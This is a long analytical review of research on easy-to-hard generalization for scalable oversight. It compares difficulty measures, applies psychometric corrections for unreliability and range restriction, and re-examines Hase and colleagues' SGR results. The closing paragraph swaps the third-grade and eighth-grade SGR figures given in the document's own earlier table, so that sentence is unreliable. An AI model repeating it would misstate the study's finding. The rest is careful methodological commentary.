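The study compared the models' difficulty estimates with their own errors using AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher difficulty estimate to a question it answered wrongly than to one it answered correctly. Chance is 0.5. The average was 0.56, and GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 0.67. The paper interprets this as a lack of self-knowledge. But the models were given the correct answers and asked to estimate difficulty for students, and a model could accurately rate a question as hard for students yet answer it easily. The result is better evidence that difficulty for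 students differs from difficulty for the model, and that one can't be used as a proxy for the other.

The models' estimates also agree more closely with each other than with student difficulty, particularly among the more capable models. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that they have correctly estimated how hard people find the questions. It also doesn't show that the models fail on the same questions, because it compares their estimates, not their answers.

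Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tested newer models on an admission test in reading and writing. GPT-5 labelled 57% of the hard questions easy, 43% medium and none hard. GPT-5.4 labelled about 5% of them hard. GPT-4.1 labelled 43% of them hard, and its labels correlated with the true levels at 0.60. The study shares three authors with *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* and seems to use the same SAT questions, so it is not independent confirmation.

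GPT-5's labels were far too low, but they still had a correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, so they put the questions in a roughly sensible order. A researcher who built a hard set from GPT-5's "hard" label would get no hard questions, but comparing the questions it labeled easy with those it labeled medium would give some useful information. Wang and colleagues also trained ConvBERT, another small language model, on questions with known difficulty levels. Its correlation was 0.63, slightly above that of the best prompted model.

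### Tests where models reproduce the order for students

The best evidence of strong agreement between human and model difficulty comes from school mathematics. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. Each of eight model configurations produced 536 simulated sets of answers. In the baseline condition, the models were prompted for the answers of a typical examinee.

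In two further conditions, each simulated student had a profile of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. The prompt stated which of the skills the student had and which were missing. Zhou and colleagues either made all 32 possible profiles equally likely or drew them in the proportions they had estimated for the real students. The table gives Spearman correlations between simulated and real pass rates over the 15 problems:

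| Model configuration | No profile | Profiles equally likely | Profiles in real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, thinking | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, non-thinking | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-thinking | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
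| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation of 0.82 without profiles is far above most of the others in this section, but with 15 problems it is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.94. It also comes from 536 simulated students who produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, and 64% of them got everything right. The correlation drops to 0.66 if Rasch difficulty replaces the pass rate.

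The figures near 0.9 depend on student data, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the proportions of the profiles from the same 536 sets of answers that they then tried to reproduce. Treating the profiles as equally likely avoids this problem, and the two thinking Gemini configurations still reach 0.83 and 0.87, but someone must still work out which skills the test involves. The fraction problems are also decades old and widely available, so the models may have seen material about them in training.

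A detailed student profile seems to work better than a general instruction. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A missing skill in the profile gives the model something specific to get wrong. Fraction subtraction suits this method because much of a problem's difficulty comes from a few procedures that a student either knows or doesn't.

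The experiment tests whether Gemini can predict where students go wrong on fraction problems that it can solve itself, so these simulated errors are not the models' own. The results support using a capable model to estimate human-labelled difficulty on some tests, but they don't show that a model's pass rate would produce the same ranking.

There is some evidence that difficulty estimated from models' own answers also agrees with difficulty for people. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which estimates from GPT-3.5's answers had a correlation of 0.87 with human difficulty. The estimates put the questions in roughly the right order, but the typical error was 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which IRT difficulty from the answers of 65 models had a correlation of only 0.35 with difficulty for students. The tests and models differ, so neither figure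 can serve as a general estimate. GPT-3.5 may have done well because an older model makes enough errors for its answers to rank the questions.

Zhou and colleagues report that another group tested simulation on a larger school test, NAEP, the national assessment in the United States. The group had models act as students at NAEP's four achievement levels, in the proportions found in the population. The simulated difficulty of the mathematics questions correlated with their real difficulty at 0.75 to 0.82. Strong agreement is therefore not limited to the 15 fraction problems, though both cases involve school mathematics and models told to imitate students.

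### Difficulty for people who grade answers

All these studies concern how hard a question is to answer. Scalable oversight also depends on how hard an answer is to judge, which can be measured by how often human graders disagree. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short answers. It used agreement between human graders to measure how hard each question was to grade, and found no detectable effect of this difficulty on the models' performance. Some of the questions that people graded most consistently were among the hardest for models to grade.

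The 890 results cover only ten questions, so there are ten values of human grading difficulty, and a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Still, agreement between graders reflects the difficulty of labelling more closely than school grade, step count or model success does.

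## What a weak correlation means and what it does to an easy/hard split

Two difficulty measures can correlate weakly because they measure different properties of a problem. Even measures of much the same property can correlate weakly if the labels are noisy, the problems cover a narrow range of difficulty, or a label has only a few levels. In either case, a split by one measure puts many problems on the wrong side according to the other. If the second measure determines how well training transfers, the split can make easy training data look better than it is.

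### Different properties or poor measurement

Psychologists face the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two very similar attempts to measure the same thing, and validity as agreement between two very different attempts. A measure can have high reliability and low validity. Kordi and colleagues tested reliability when they refitted their IRT model on random subsets of the same leaderboard, and validity when they compared IRT difficulty with grade level.

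Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither measures the intended property, only one does, or the property is not a single thing. In one of their examples, a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, three of the test's subtests correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. "Difficulty" may similarly be one word for several properties.

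Measures can also agree for the wrong reason. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, classmates rated schoolchildren on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The four ratings correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, but each correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The classmates' general opinion of a child probably influenced all four ratings.

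MDL and IRT difficulty could share errors because both depend on how models respond to a reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, good models give it a low probability and are marked wrong, so the question looks hard on both measures. A high correlation between MDL and IRT difficulty would therefore be weaker evidence that they capture real difficulty than an equally high correlation between IRT difficulty and teachers' ratings.

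### Unreliable labels

The standard treatment of noisy measurements comes from Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named. As Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, explains, Spearman's 1904 work divided each observed score into a true score and an error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

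Here reliability is a number from 0 to 1. For expert ratings, it could be the correlation between two annotators who rate the same questions independently. Suppose the true correlation between two measures is 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.37. Collecting more problems doesn't correct this, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out. The 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro make its correlations precise, but any noise in the labels still pulls them towards zero.

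Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation. For school drive in the schoolchildren example, the observed correlation was 0.16 and the reliabilities were 0.89 and 0.36, so the corrected correlation is only 0.28. The highest correlation that Hase and colleagues reported between MDL and a human measure on ARC was 0.14. Even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.28.

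Noise explains even less of the disagreement with IRT difficulty. The IRT rankings are almost perfectly reliable for the leaderboard's population of models, so nearly all the noise would have to be in the other measure. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the observed correlation were 0.2, the other measure's reliability would have to be about 0.06, so two annotators would hardly agree. Smaller corrections are plausible. For example, different people might write solutions to the same GSM8K problem with different numbers of steps. If their step counts correlated at 0.7, correcting for this noise would raise the correlation between step count and IRT difficulty from the observed 0.49 to 0.59.

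Unreliability can't explain the correlation of about zero between expert rating and grade level on ARC. Correcting for unreliability divides the correlation by a positive number unless one of the measures is pure noise, so a correlation of zero stays zero. Neither measure is pure noise, because Llama 2 70B's accuracy falls as either one rises. The two must therefore measure mostly different properties, which fits the explanation by Hase and colleagues that exam writers vary difficulty within each grade.

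A more direct approach is to measure each property several times. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, an update of Campbell and Fiske's framework, uses several indicators of each variable to estimate the correlations between the underlying variables. For difficulty, this would require several annotators' ratings or several independently written solutions for each problem.

### Restriction of range

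A correlation also falls when a sample contains only a narrow band of difficulty. Height predicts success at basketball fairly well among adults in general, but less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If the relationship is linear with equal scatter throughout, and the selection is on one of the two measures, the correlation in the narrower sample is:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

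Here r is the correlation in the full population, and u is the standard deviation of the selected measure in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.4, the correlation falls to 0.24 / √0.6976, or about 0.29. Two measures that agree fairly well across the population can therefore seem weakly related in a benchmark where the selected measure varies less than half as much.

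The clearest case is MATH, since Kordi and colleagues used only problems from Level 5. Step count and IRT difficulty still vary within that level, but selecting on level can change the correlation between them. If relationships are linear and similar at every level, the correlation within a level is:

(r_SD − r_SL × r_DL) / √((1 − r_SL²) × (1 − r_DL²))

Suppose that, over all five competition levels, step count and IRT difficulty each correlate with level at 0.6 and with each other at 0.3. Within Level 5, the correlation between them would then be (0.30 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about −0.09, close to the −0.08 that Kordi and colleagues found. Step count could therefore be a moderately useful measure for MATH as a whole even though it is useless within Level 5. The correlations in this example are invented, so they don't show that this is what happened. Looking only at Level 5 also doesn't remove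 every correlation, since answer length reportedly correlates with IRT difficulty at 0.56 on the same problems.

ARC may have a milder version of the same problem. Kordi and colleagues used only Challenge Set questions, while Hase and colleagues also included the Easy Set. If leaving out the Easy Set removed many questions that are easy for language models, IRT difficulty covers a narrower range in Kordi and colleagues' sample, and its correlations with human labels would be lower than over all of ARC. School level also has a limited range in most of these datasets. A dataset that ran from third grade to college would probably show a stronger correlation between school level and model difficulty.

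Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations are especially hard to interpret when the sample restricts some variables more than others. This applies to a table of correlations from several benchmarks, because each benchmark's problems were selected differently.

### Few levels and averages over levels

A label with few levels can't reproduce a fine ranking, however accurate it is. MMLU's school level divides the questions that Hase and colleagues used into 1,143 from high school and 603 from college. Suppose that every college question were harder than every high school question on some finely graded measure. The Spearman correlation would still be below 1, because the label treats all the questions within each level as tied. For a large dataset, the highest possible correlation between a label and an untied measure is:

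√(1 − the sum of the cubed shares of the levels)

When two levels hold 65.5% and 34.5% of the questions, the maximum correlation is about 0.82. It is 0.94 for three levels of equal size and 0.99 for six. Ties therefore have little effect on measures such as grade level in ARC, unless most of the questions fall into one or two grades. Ties also reduce weak correlations only slightly. If difficulty is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.29 with a finely graded version of school level becomes about 0.23 with the two-level version.

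Averages have the opposite effect and make a weak relationship look strong. This is how Hase and colleagues could find low correlations between their measures even though average accuracy fell from the easy level to the hard level for almost all of them. If the levels are equally large and the relationship is linear, the correlation between level and average outcome is about:

r / √(r² + (1 − r²) / n)

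Here r is the correlation over individual problems and n is the number of problems in each level. With r = 0.1 and n = 300, the correlation over level averages is 0.87. A chart of average accuracy by level would show a clear trend, but the level would account for only 1% of the variation in accuracy between problems.

The accuracy figures from Hase and colleagues can be converted into correlations between a question's difficulty group (easy or hard) and whether the model answered it wrong. When ARC questions were split by grade level, Llama 2 70B's accuracy was 4 points lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones. The correlation would be about 0.07 if the two groups were equally large. When GSM8K questions were split by step count, the drop was almost 45 points, and the correlation would be about 0.45 under the same assumption.

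### How much two splits overlap

Employers face a similar problem when they choose applicants by a test that only partly predicts success at work. Taylor and Russell (1939) calculated what share of the chosen applicants would succeed. If half of an employer's present workers count as successful, the test correlates with success at 0.50, and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants, 84% of those hired will succeed.

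The same calculation gives the overlap between two difficulty splits, with measure A as the test and measure B as success at work. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the formula for normally distributed variables:

share of A's hard problems that B also counts as hard = P(A ≥ a and B ≥ b) / P(A ≥ a)

The cutoffs are *a* and *b*. At the 70th percentile, both are 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows where A's hardest 30% of problems fall on B's scale. The last column is the difference in average B difficulty between A's hardest 30% and easiest 30%, in standard deviations.

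| Correlation between A and B | Also hard by B | Medium by B | Easy by B | Easy–hard gap on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 40% | 26% | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 39% | 18% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 37% | 11% | 1.16 |
| 0.7 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 1.62 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.32 |

In a dataset of 1,000 problems where difficulty measures A and B have a correlation of 0.3, about 128 of the 300 problems that are hard by A are also hard by B, while 117 are medium and 55 are easy. A random selection of 300 problems would include about 90 that are hard by B. The easy and hard sets defined by A differ by 2.32 standard deviations on A but only 0.70 on B.

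More extreme cutoffs widen the gap on B but leave it much smaller than the gap on A. If researchers compare the hardest tenth with the easiest tenth by A, the two groups differ by 3.51 standard deviations on A and 1.05 on B. Only about 22% of the problems in A's hardest tenth are also in B's hardest tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The table is only a rough guide, because real measures are not exactly normal and the cutoffs set by hand don't produce groups of 30%. By the table, step count and IRT difficulty on GSM8K, with a correlation of 0.49, would share about half of their hard problems. Grade level and IRT difficulty on ARC would be near the top of the table, since each grade has roughly equal numbers of questions in every IRT bin. With a negative correlation, the "hard" set by one measure is easier on average by the other. This would happen if MMLU-Pro were split by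 answer length, which has a correlation of −0.28 with IRT difficulty.

The correlation should describe the split the researcher actually makes, so correcting it isn't always appropriate. Splitting a dataset by noisy expert ratings produces a noisy split, so correcting for the noise in the ratings would be a mistake. Correcting for noise in measure B is reasonable if the question is how far the split separates problems by B's true values. Range restriction needs no correction when the researcher splits the restricted dataset. For example, if the correlation is 0.6 across all school levels but 0.29 within the benchmark, 0.29 is the relevant figure for a split of the benchmark.

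### How an imprecise split raises the SGR

Suppose a researcher labels problems "easy" or "hard" by tossing a coin. The two training sets are then random samples from the same dataset, so a model should learn about equally well from either. If training helps, the SGR will be 100%, apart from chance differences. This doesn't show whether training on easy problems helps with hard ones, because neither training set is easier than the other.

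A weakly correlated measure separates easy problems from hard ones better than a coin toss would, but worse than a perfect measure would. The following model illustrates the effect, but it is not an estimate for any real dataset. It assumes that a single property, true difficulty, determines how well training transfers, and that true difficulty and the researcher's measure are both normally distributed. It also assumes that the benefit of training falls in proportion to the difference in average true difficulty between the training and test problems.

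Suppose that, with a perfect split, training on hard data raises accuracy on hard test problems by 10 points and training on easy data raises it by 4, for an SGR of 40%. The two training sets differ by 2.32 standard deviations in true difficulty, which reduces the gain from easy data by 6 points. If the researcher's measure correlates with true difficulty at only 0.3, the sets differ by 0.70 standard deviations, which reduces the gain by 1.8 points. Easy data then give 8.2 of the 10 points, so the SGR rises to 82% even though the model's ability to learn from easy problems hasn't changed.

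In general, this model gives:

observed SGR = 1 − correlation × (1 − SGR with a perfect split)

The result depends somewhat on the assumption about how difficulty affects training. In a second version, harder training problems are more useful however hard the test is. With a perfect split, hard data again give 10 points and easy data give 4, so data of average difficulty give 7. When the correlation is 0.3, the "hard" set gives 7.9 points and the "easy" set gives 6.1, for an SGR of 77%.

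| Correlation with true difficulty | SGR, first version | SGR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 54% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |

The first version can also be used to estimate the SGR under a perfect split from the observed SGR. With a correlation of 0.3, an observed SGR of 70% corresponds to 0% with a perfect split, 90% corresponds to 67%, and 97% corresponds to 90%. If the measures Hase and colleagues used were this imprecise and the model were right, the 70% to 100% they usually found would be compatible with anything from no useful transfer to complete transfer. The conversion also more than triples any error in the observed SGR. An SGR very close to 100% could still be good evidence of transfer, but only with a very small margin of error.

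An imprecise split makes the easy and hard training sets more alike, which moves the SGR towards 100%. Imprecision is therefore unlikely to explain a low SGR, although chance still can when hard training data help only a little. If easy training data do badly with an imprecise split, they should do at least as badly with a better one.

Both versions use only the average difficulty of each training set, but the mix of problems could matter too. With a correlation of 0.3, about 18% of the "easy" problems are among the hardest 30% by true difficulty. Hase and colleagues used 10 examples in their ARC and MMLU prompts and 160 for other training methods, so these "easy" sets would contain about 2 and 29 such problems, respectively. If a few hard examples are enough to show a model what to do, they would raise the SGR even higher than the linear model predicts. But if transfer really is almost complete,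 an imprecise split changes very little, because a perfect split would also give an SGR near 100%.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that this kind of overlap is one reason earlier studies may have overestimated transfer. The argument is strongest for measures that barely predict whether a model will fail, such as grade level on ARC. It is weaker for step count on GSM8K, where accuracy differs by almost 45 points between the easy and hard problems.

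### When more than one kind of difficulty affects transfer

The model assumes that one true difficulty controls transfer, but it doesn't specify which measure comes closest to it, and a weak correlation between two measures doesn't show this either. If IRT difficulty is closest, a split by grade level is imprecise. But transfer might depend mainly on whether the training problems cover the required knowledge, which grade level could reflect better. In that case, a split by IRT difficulty would be imprecise, and its SGR would be too high.

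There may also be no single true difficulty. A problem can be hard because it requires advanced knowledge, takes many steps, or includes a misleading answer option. If these properties affect transfer separately, a split by grade level is a good way to test whether training on lower grades is enough for higher grades. A split by step count tests whether training on problems with few steps is enough for problems with many, so the two results can differ without either being wrong.

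For scalable oversight, what matters is whether people can label a problem correctly. Most adults can label the question about the rolling ball, although it is in the hardest tenth of ARC questions for models. If human labellers can supply many such questions, then including them in the "easy" training set is not a flaw in the experiment. An SGR of 82% could then be the right figure for scalable oversight, even if it would be 40% with a split by model difficulty. This argument holds only if the human measure tracks how hard problems are to label, which neither grade level nor step count measures directly.

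Low correlations between difficulty measures can strengthen the evidence for transfer. If the measures ranked the problems in almost the same order, repeating the experiment with each one would be like running the same experiment several times. When the measures are nearly unrelated, each split is a separate test of whether training on easy data works. Campbell and Fiske likewise give more weight to agreement between independent methods, but they mean agreement between the measurements themselves. Here the training experiments give similar results even though the measures disagree about which problems are hard.

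An SGR close to 100% for every split would count against the idea that any one of the measured properties greatly reduces transfer. If grade level alone determined transfer and a perfect split gave an SGR of 40%, the split by grade would show that 40%. Noise in the labels would hide only part of the drop. With a reliability of 0.6, the labels would correlate with the true property at √0.6, or 0.77, and the first version of the model would give an SGR of about 54%.

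Agreement between the splits leaves two other possibilities open. Transfer could depend on a property that none of the measures captures well, which would make every split imprecise and every SGR high. Or several properties could each reduce transfer a little, with the losses adding up.

Suppose four unrelated properties contribute equally to true difficulty, and a researcher can measure each perfectly. Each measure then correlates with true difficulty at 1/√4, or 0.5. If a split by all four properties together would give an SGR of 40%, the first version of the model gives 70% for a split by any one of them. Four independent experiments, one for each property, would all give 70% and overestimate the SGR for problems that are hard in every respect. Problems that even experts struggle to label may well be hard in every respect, since they can require specialised knowledge, long reasoning and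 careful reading all at once.

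## One transfer test repeated under several difficulty measures

Hase and colleagues ran the main experiment that repeats one transfer test under several difficulty measures. Most of their results are for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. There seems to be no published replication with newer models and the same measures.

### Training and testing

Hase and colleagues taught each task in three ways, with training questions from either the easy set or the hard set:

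- **In-context learning** means putting solved examples in the prompt. The model's weights don't change. The prompts had 10 examples for ARC and MMLU and 8 for StrategyQA and GSM8K.
- **Linear probing** also leaves the model as it is. The researchers ran each question through the model once with each answer option, recorded 16,384 numbers from the model's internal state each time, and fitted a weight for each number so that correct options got the highest scores.
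- **QLoRA** is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed.

The examples for StrategyQA and GSM8K usually included written reasoning, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

Probing and QLoRA used 160 training questions. Hase and colleagues would have preferred more, but MMLU had only 603 college questions to supply both the hard training data and the hard test. With so little data, QLoRA made only about 12 updates to the added weights. The "hard" condition, which Hase and colleagues treat as an upper bound, therefore measures accuracy after training on a small amount of hard data. Thousands of hard examples might raise accuracy further, and these experiments can't show whether easy data would do as well.

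The researchers repeated each experiment with five random selections of training questions. To estimate the uncertainty, they put each condition's results in a table with a row for each test question and a column for each selection. They then randomly resampled the rows and columns 100,000 times, recalculating the SGR each time. This block bootstrap accounts for chance in both the test questions and the training questions. But five prompts of 10 examples contain at most 50 different training questions, so the estimate of how much the choice of examples matters is based on little data.

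### SGR under each measure

Since Llama 2 70B's accuracy falls as difficulty rises under nearly every measure, these splits are better than a coin toss. The table gives the SGR for in-context learning, with 95% intervals:

| Dataset and measure | SGR on hard test questions | Interval for hard questions | SGR on all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 96% ± 10 | 86% to 106% | 100% ± 9 |
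| ARC, expert rating | 98% ± 36 | 62% to 134% | 96% ± 8 |
| ARC, Bloom skill | 100% ± 20 | 80% to 120% | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU, school level | 97% ± 59 | 38% to 156% | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA, step count | 72% ± 93 | −21% to 165% | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8K, step count | 79% ± 60 | 19% to 139% | 98% ± 39 |

All six estimates for hard questions are between 70% and 100%, the range that Hase and colleagues give as their main result, but only the intervals for grade level and Bloom skill on ARC lie entirely above 70%. The MMLU interval is compatible with easy data giving less than half the benefit of hard data, and the StrategyQA interval with easy data giving no benefit.

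The reported p-values test whether the SGR differs from zero, that is, whether easy examples help more than no examples. The p-value for StrategyQA is 0.079, so even this is not established there at the usual 5% level. The other five are below 0.02. None of the tests addresses the more interesting claim that easy data are as good as hard data.

The intervals are much narrower when the test includes all questions, and the lowest value in any of them is 55%, for StrategyQA. But a model can do well on the full test by doing well on the easy and medium questions, so these results don't isolate performance on the hard ones. On GSM8K, training on easy data gave better results than training on hard data for easy and medium problems, and worse results for hard ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out, giving an SGR of 98%. Hase and colleagues offer this result as a reason to be less concerned about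 GSM8K. But the hard problems are the ones that matter for scalable oversight, and the estimate for those is 79%.

The published table lists 1,588 hard test questions for each of the three ARC measures, which is probably wrong because the measures count different questions as hard and their cutoffs were set by hand. The interval for expert rating is more than three times as wide as the interval for grade level, which suggests that far fewer questions had the top expert rating.

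### The size of the supervision gap

The ARC results are the most precise and the only ones that compare several human difficulty labels on the same questions. Easy data did about as well as hard data whether difficulty was measured by expert rating or grade level, which are almost uncorrelated on ARC. This is the study's best evidence that transfer doesn't depend on the measure.

The effect is small, however. When Hase and colleagues drew the examples at random from all of ARC, accuracy on the full test rose from 85.9% with no examples to 91.8% with ten. If the gap on hard questions is similar, SGRs of 0% and 100% differ by only about 6 points of accuracy. The estimate of 96% for grade level then means that accuracy is about a quarter of a point lower with easy examples than with hard ones. The 6-point gain is still worthwhile, since it removes about 40% of the model's errors.

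The "hard" ARC questions were also not very hard for this model, which answered 86% to 90% of them correctly, depending on the measure, when given easy examples in the prompt. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about questions that the model mostly gets wrong.

An imprecise split could also have inflated these values. If grade level correlates at only 0.3 with whatever property controls transfer, the linear model in the previous section lowers the estimate from 96% to 87% and the lower end of the interval from 86% to 53%.

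The other datasets have larger gaps between no examples and random examples. These figures are for all test questions:

| Dataset | No examples | In-context learning | Gain | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9% | 91.8% | 5.8 points | 89.5% |
| MMLU | 48.3% | 56.8% | 8.5 points | 52.8% |
| StrategyQA | 62.4% | 72.9% | 10.5 points | 75.1% |
| GSM8K | 4.8% | 56.2% | 51.4 points | 52.6% |

GSM8K shows that SGR can obscure how much accuracy is lost by using easy examples. With easy examples, the model solved 23.7% of the hard problems. If it solved at most 4.8% of them with no examples, an SGR of 79% implies that hard examples raised accuracy to about 29% or 30%. Using easy examples instead of hard ones would then have lowered accuracy by 5 or 6 points, many times the loss on ARC, although the two SGR values are only 17 percentage points apart.

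A very small gap has the opposite effect. Hase and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on college MMLU questions and found an SGR of 109% for the 7B model, 75% for the 13B model and 97% for the 70B model. At each size, accuracy with easy examples was within 0.4 points of accuracy with hard examples. For the 13B model, the missing 25% of the gap is therefore at most 0.4 points, so the whole gap is at most 1.6 points, or about 10 of the 603 college questions. An SGR based on so few questions is close to meaningless. The 0.4-point figure is more informative, and it supports their statement that easy and hard examples worked about equally well at every size.

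They go further and conclude that scalable oversight does not become harder as models scale up. Hase likewise expects easy data to remain about as good as hard data in similar settings as models improve. That is a lot to infer from three sizes of one model family and one difficulty measure with only two levels.

### Whether the result is the same for every measure

Hase and colleagues describe their result as robust across six human measures and one model-derived measure. The six rows with intervals cover only four of these measures, because school level and step count each appear in two datasets. For the other three, question length, answer length and MDL, they plotted results for Llama 2 70B with in-context learning and report that the SGR remains high.

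They ran none of these additional measures on GSM8K. Each GSM8K answer can take up to 300 tokens of reasoning, and repeating this for every split would have required a lot of compute with a 70B model. As a result, they split GSM8K in only one way, even though it is the dataset where difficulty affects accuracy most.

The two lowest values in the table both come from splits by step count, which may mean that transfer is worse when difficulty means more steps. The GSM8K split should also be more precise than the ARC splits, and its SGR therefore less inflated. Hase and colleagues also found that, on the reasoning datasets, several models of about 70B parameters answer hard questions less accurately as the training examples get easier. They cite Fu and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 models did better on StrategyQA and GSM8K when the prompt examples had more reasoning steps.

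But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the difficulty measure, because StrategyQA and GSM8K also differ from ARC and MMLU in subject matter, use of written reasoning and size of the supervision gap. The intervals are also so wide that all six true values could be equal. Splitting GSM8K by question length would be a better test of the measure's effect, since the problems and the method would stay the same. If that split gave an SGR near 100% while step count still gave about 79%, the choice of measure would be the likely reason.

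The training method also matters somewhat. With QLoRA, the SGR stays between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but transfer on GSM8K looks worse. Hase and colleagues emphasise that the SGR is high for in-context learning and QLoRA, which they call the two most effective methods. But linear probing was as accurate as QLoRA on ARC (89.5% for both) and slightly more accurate on MMLU (53.0% against 52.8%). It was less accurate only on StrategyQA, so its accuracy is not a good reason to discount its results on ARC and MMLU.

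### When easy data cost less or have fewer errors

In one of Hase and colleagues' experiments, different difficulty measures did give different results on the same questions. They assumed that a hard training question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, and compared linear probes whose training data cost the same to label. For example, they compared an "easy" probe trained on 40 questions with a "hard" probe trained on 20. The training sets ranged from 10 to 320 questions.

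In most cases, easy data gave better accuracy on hard questions than hard data did. Easy data clearly did better when the split was by grade level or expert rating on ARC, or by school level on MMLU. When the split was by Bloom skill on ARC or by step count on StrategyQA, hard data eventually caught up or did better. On ARC, then, whether a researcher with a large enough budget should choose easy or hard data can depend on which human label defines difficulty. The SGR table doesn't show this difference, and Bloom skill has the highest value in it.

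In a second experiment, Hase and colleagues mislabelled a share of the easy MMLU questions and twice that share of the college questions. Easy data became the better choice when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. They consider such error rates plausible because estimates of expert accuracy are about 90% for MMLU and at most 72% for the graduate-level questions in GPQA.

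Both experiments depend on the 2:1 ratio: the lower the ratio, the more the comparison favours hard data. The evidence for this ratio in the cost experiment is that the MMLU selection has almost twice as many high school questions as college questions. But the number of questions in a benchmark is only loosely related to what each one cost to write and label.

### Training on third-grade questions

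High school and college science are not very far apart. To test a wider gap, Hase and colleagues kept the college MMLU questions as the test and took the training examples from lower grades in ARC. With in-context learning, the results for Llama 2 70B were:

| Training examples | Source | SGR on college questions |
|---|---|---|
| High school | MMLU | 97% |
| 8th grade | ARC | 74% |
| 3rd grade | ARC | 57% |

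They conclude that transfer may begin to decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough. The fall from 97% to 74% is hard to interpret, because the examples change from MMLU to ARC at the same time as they become easier. MMLU questions may be better preparation for other MMLU questions. The fall from 74% to 57% is easier to interpret, since both sets of examples come from ARC.

The difference in accuracy is also small. If the gap on college questions is close to the 8.5 points for all their MMLU questions, 17 percentage points of SGR amount to about 1.4 points of accuracy, or about nine questions out of 603. The decline is plausible but poorly established, partly because the intervals that Hase and colleagues show for this experiment account for chance in the test questions but not in the choice of training examples.

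The same assumption reconciles two descriptions of the result that sound quite different. Hase writes that scores on college questions are almost as good after training on third-grade questions as after training on college questions. An SGR of 57% would put the model less than 4 points behind, which could fairly be called "almost as good", even though it had lost over 40% of the benefit of training. (The figure that opens the paper, which makes the same point, shows another model, Mixtral 8x7B.)

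Within single datasets, Hase and colleagues often found little difference between training on medium and on easy questions. This is reassuring if medium questions are the hardest that people can label reliably, but the comparison covers a much narrower range of difficulty than third grade to college.

### What the examples teach the model

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model learned most of the relevant knowledge in pre-training, its initial training on a large body of text, and that a few examples lead it to use that knowledge. On this view, called elicitation, the difficulty of the examples hardly matters. They mention, as one possible mechanism, that the examples might encourage the model to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which could work the same way for easy and hard questions.

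The GSM8K results fit this explanation well. Eight solved examples raised accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so it must have been able to do most of the calculations already.

A high SGR could also mean that the examples teach only the format, such as what kind of answer to give and how to write it. As a control, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format as the test, 50 for MMLU and 40 for StrategyQA, such as which of cheese, apple, carrot and bread is usually yellow. They used these as prompt examples in place of science questions or trivia. If these prompts worked as well as high school science questions, a high SGR would show only that the format is enough, whatever the difficulty of the examples.

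Their written argument against the format explanation relies on a different result, that third- and eighth-grade questions from ARC improve accuracy on college questions from MMLU, even though ARC is a different dataset. This argument is weak because the two datasets have nearly the same format. Both consist of multiple-choice questions, usually with four options, and the study used the same prompt template for both. A model that learned only this format would also improve on MMLU.

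The difference between third-grade and eighth-grade examples is better evidence. If only the format mattered, the grade of the ARC examples should make no difference, but the SGR was 74% with third-grade examples and 57% with eighth-grade ones. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, it also counts against the claim that the difficulty of the examples hardly matters.

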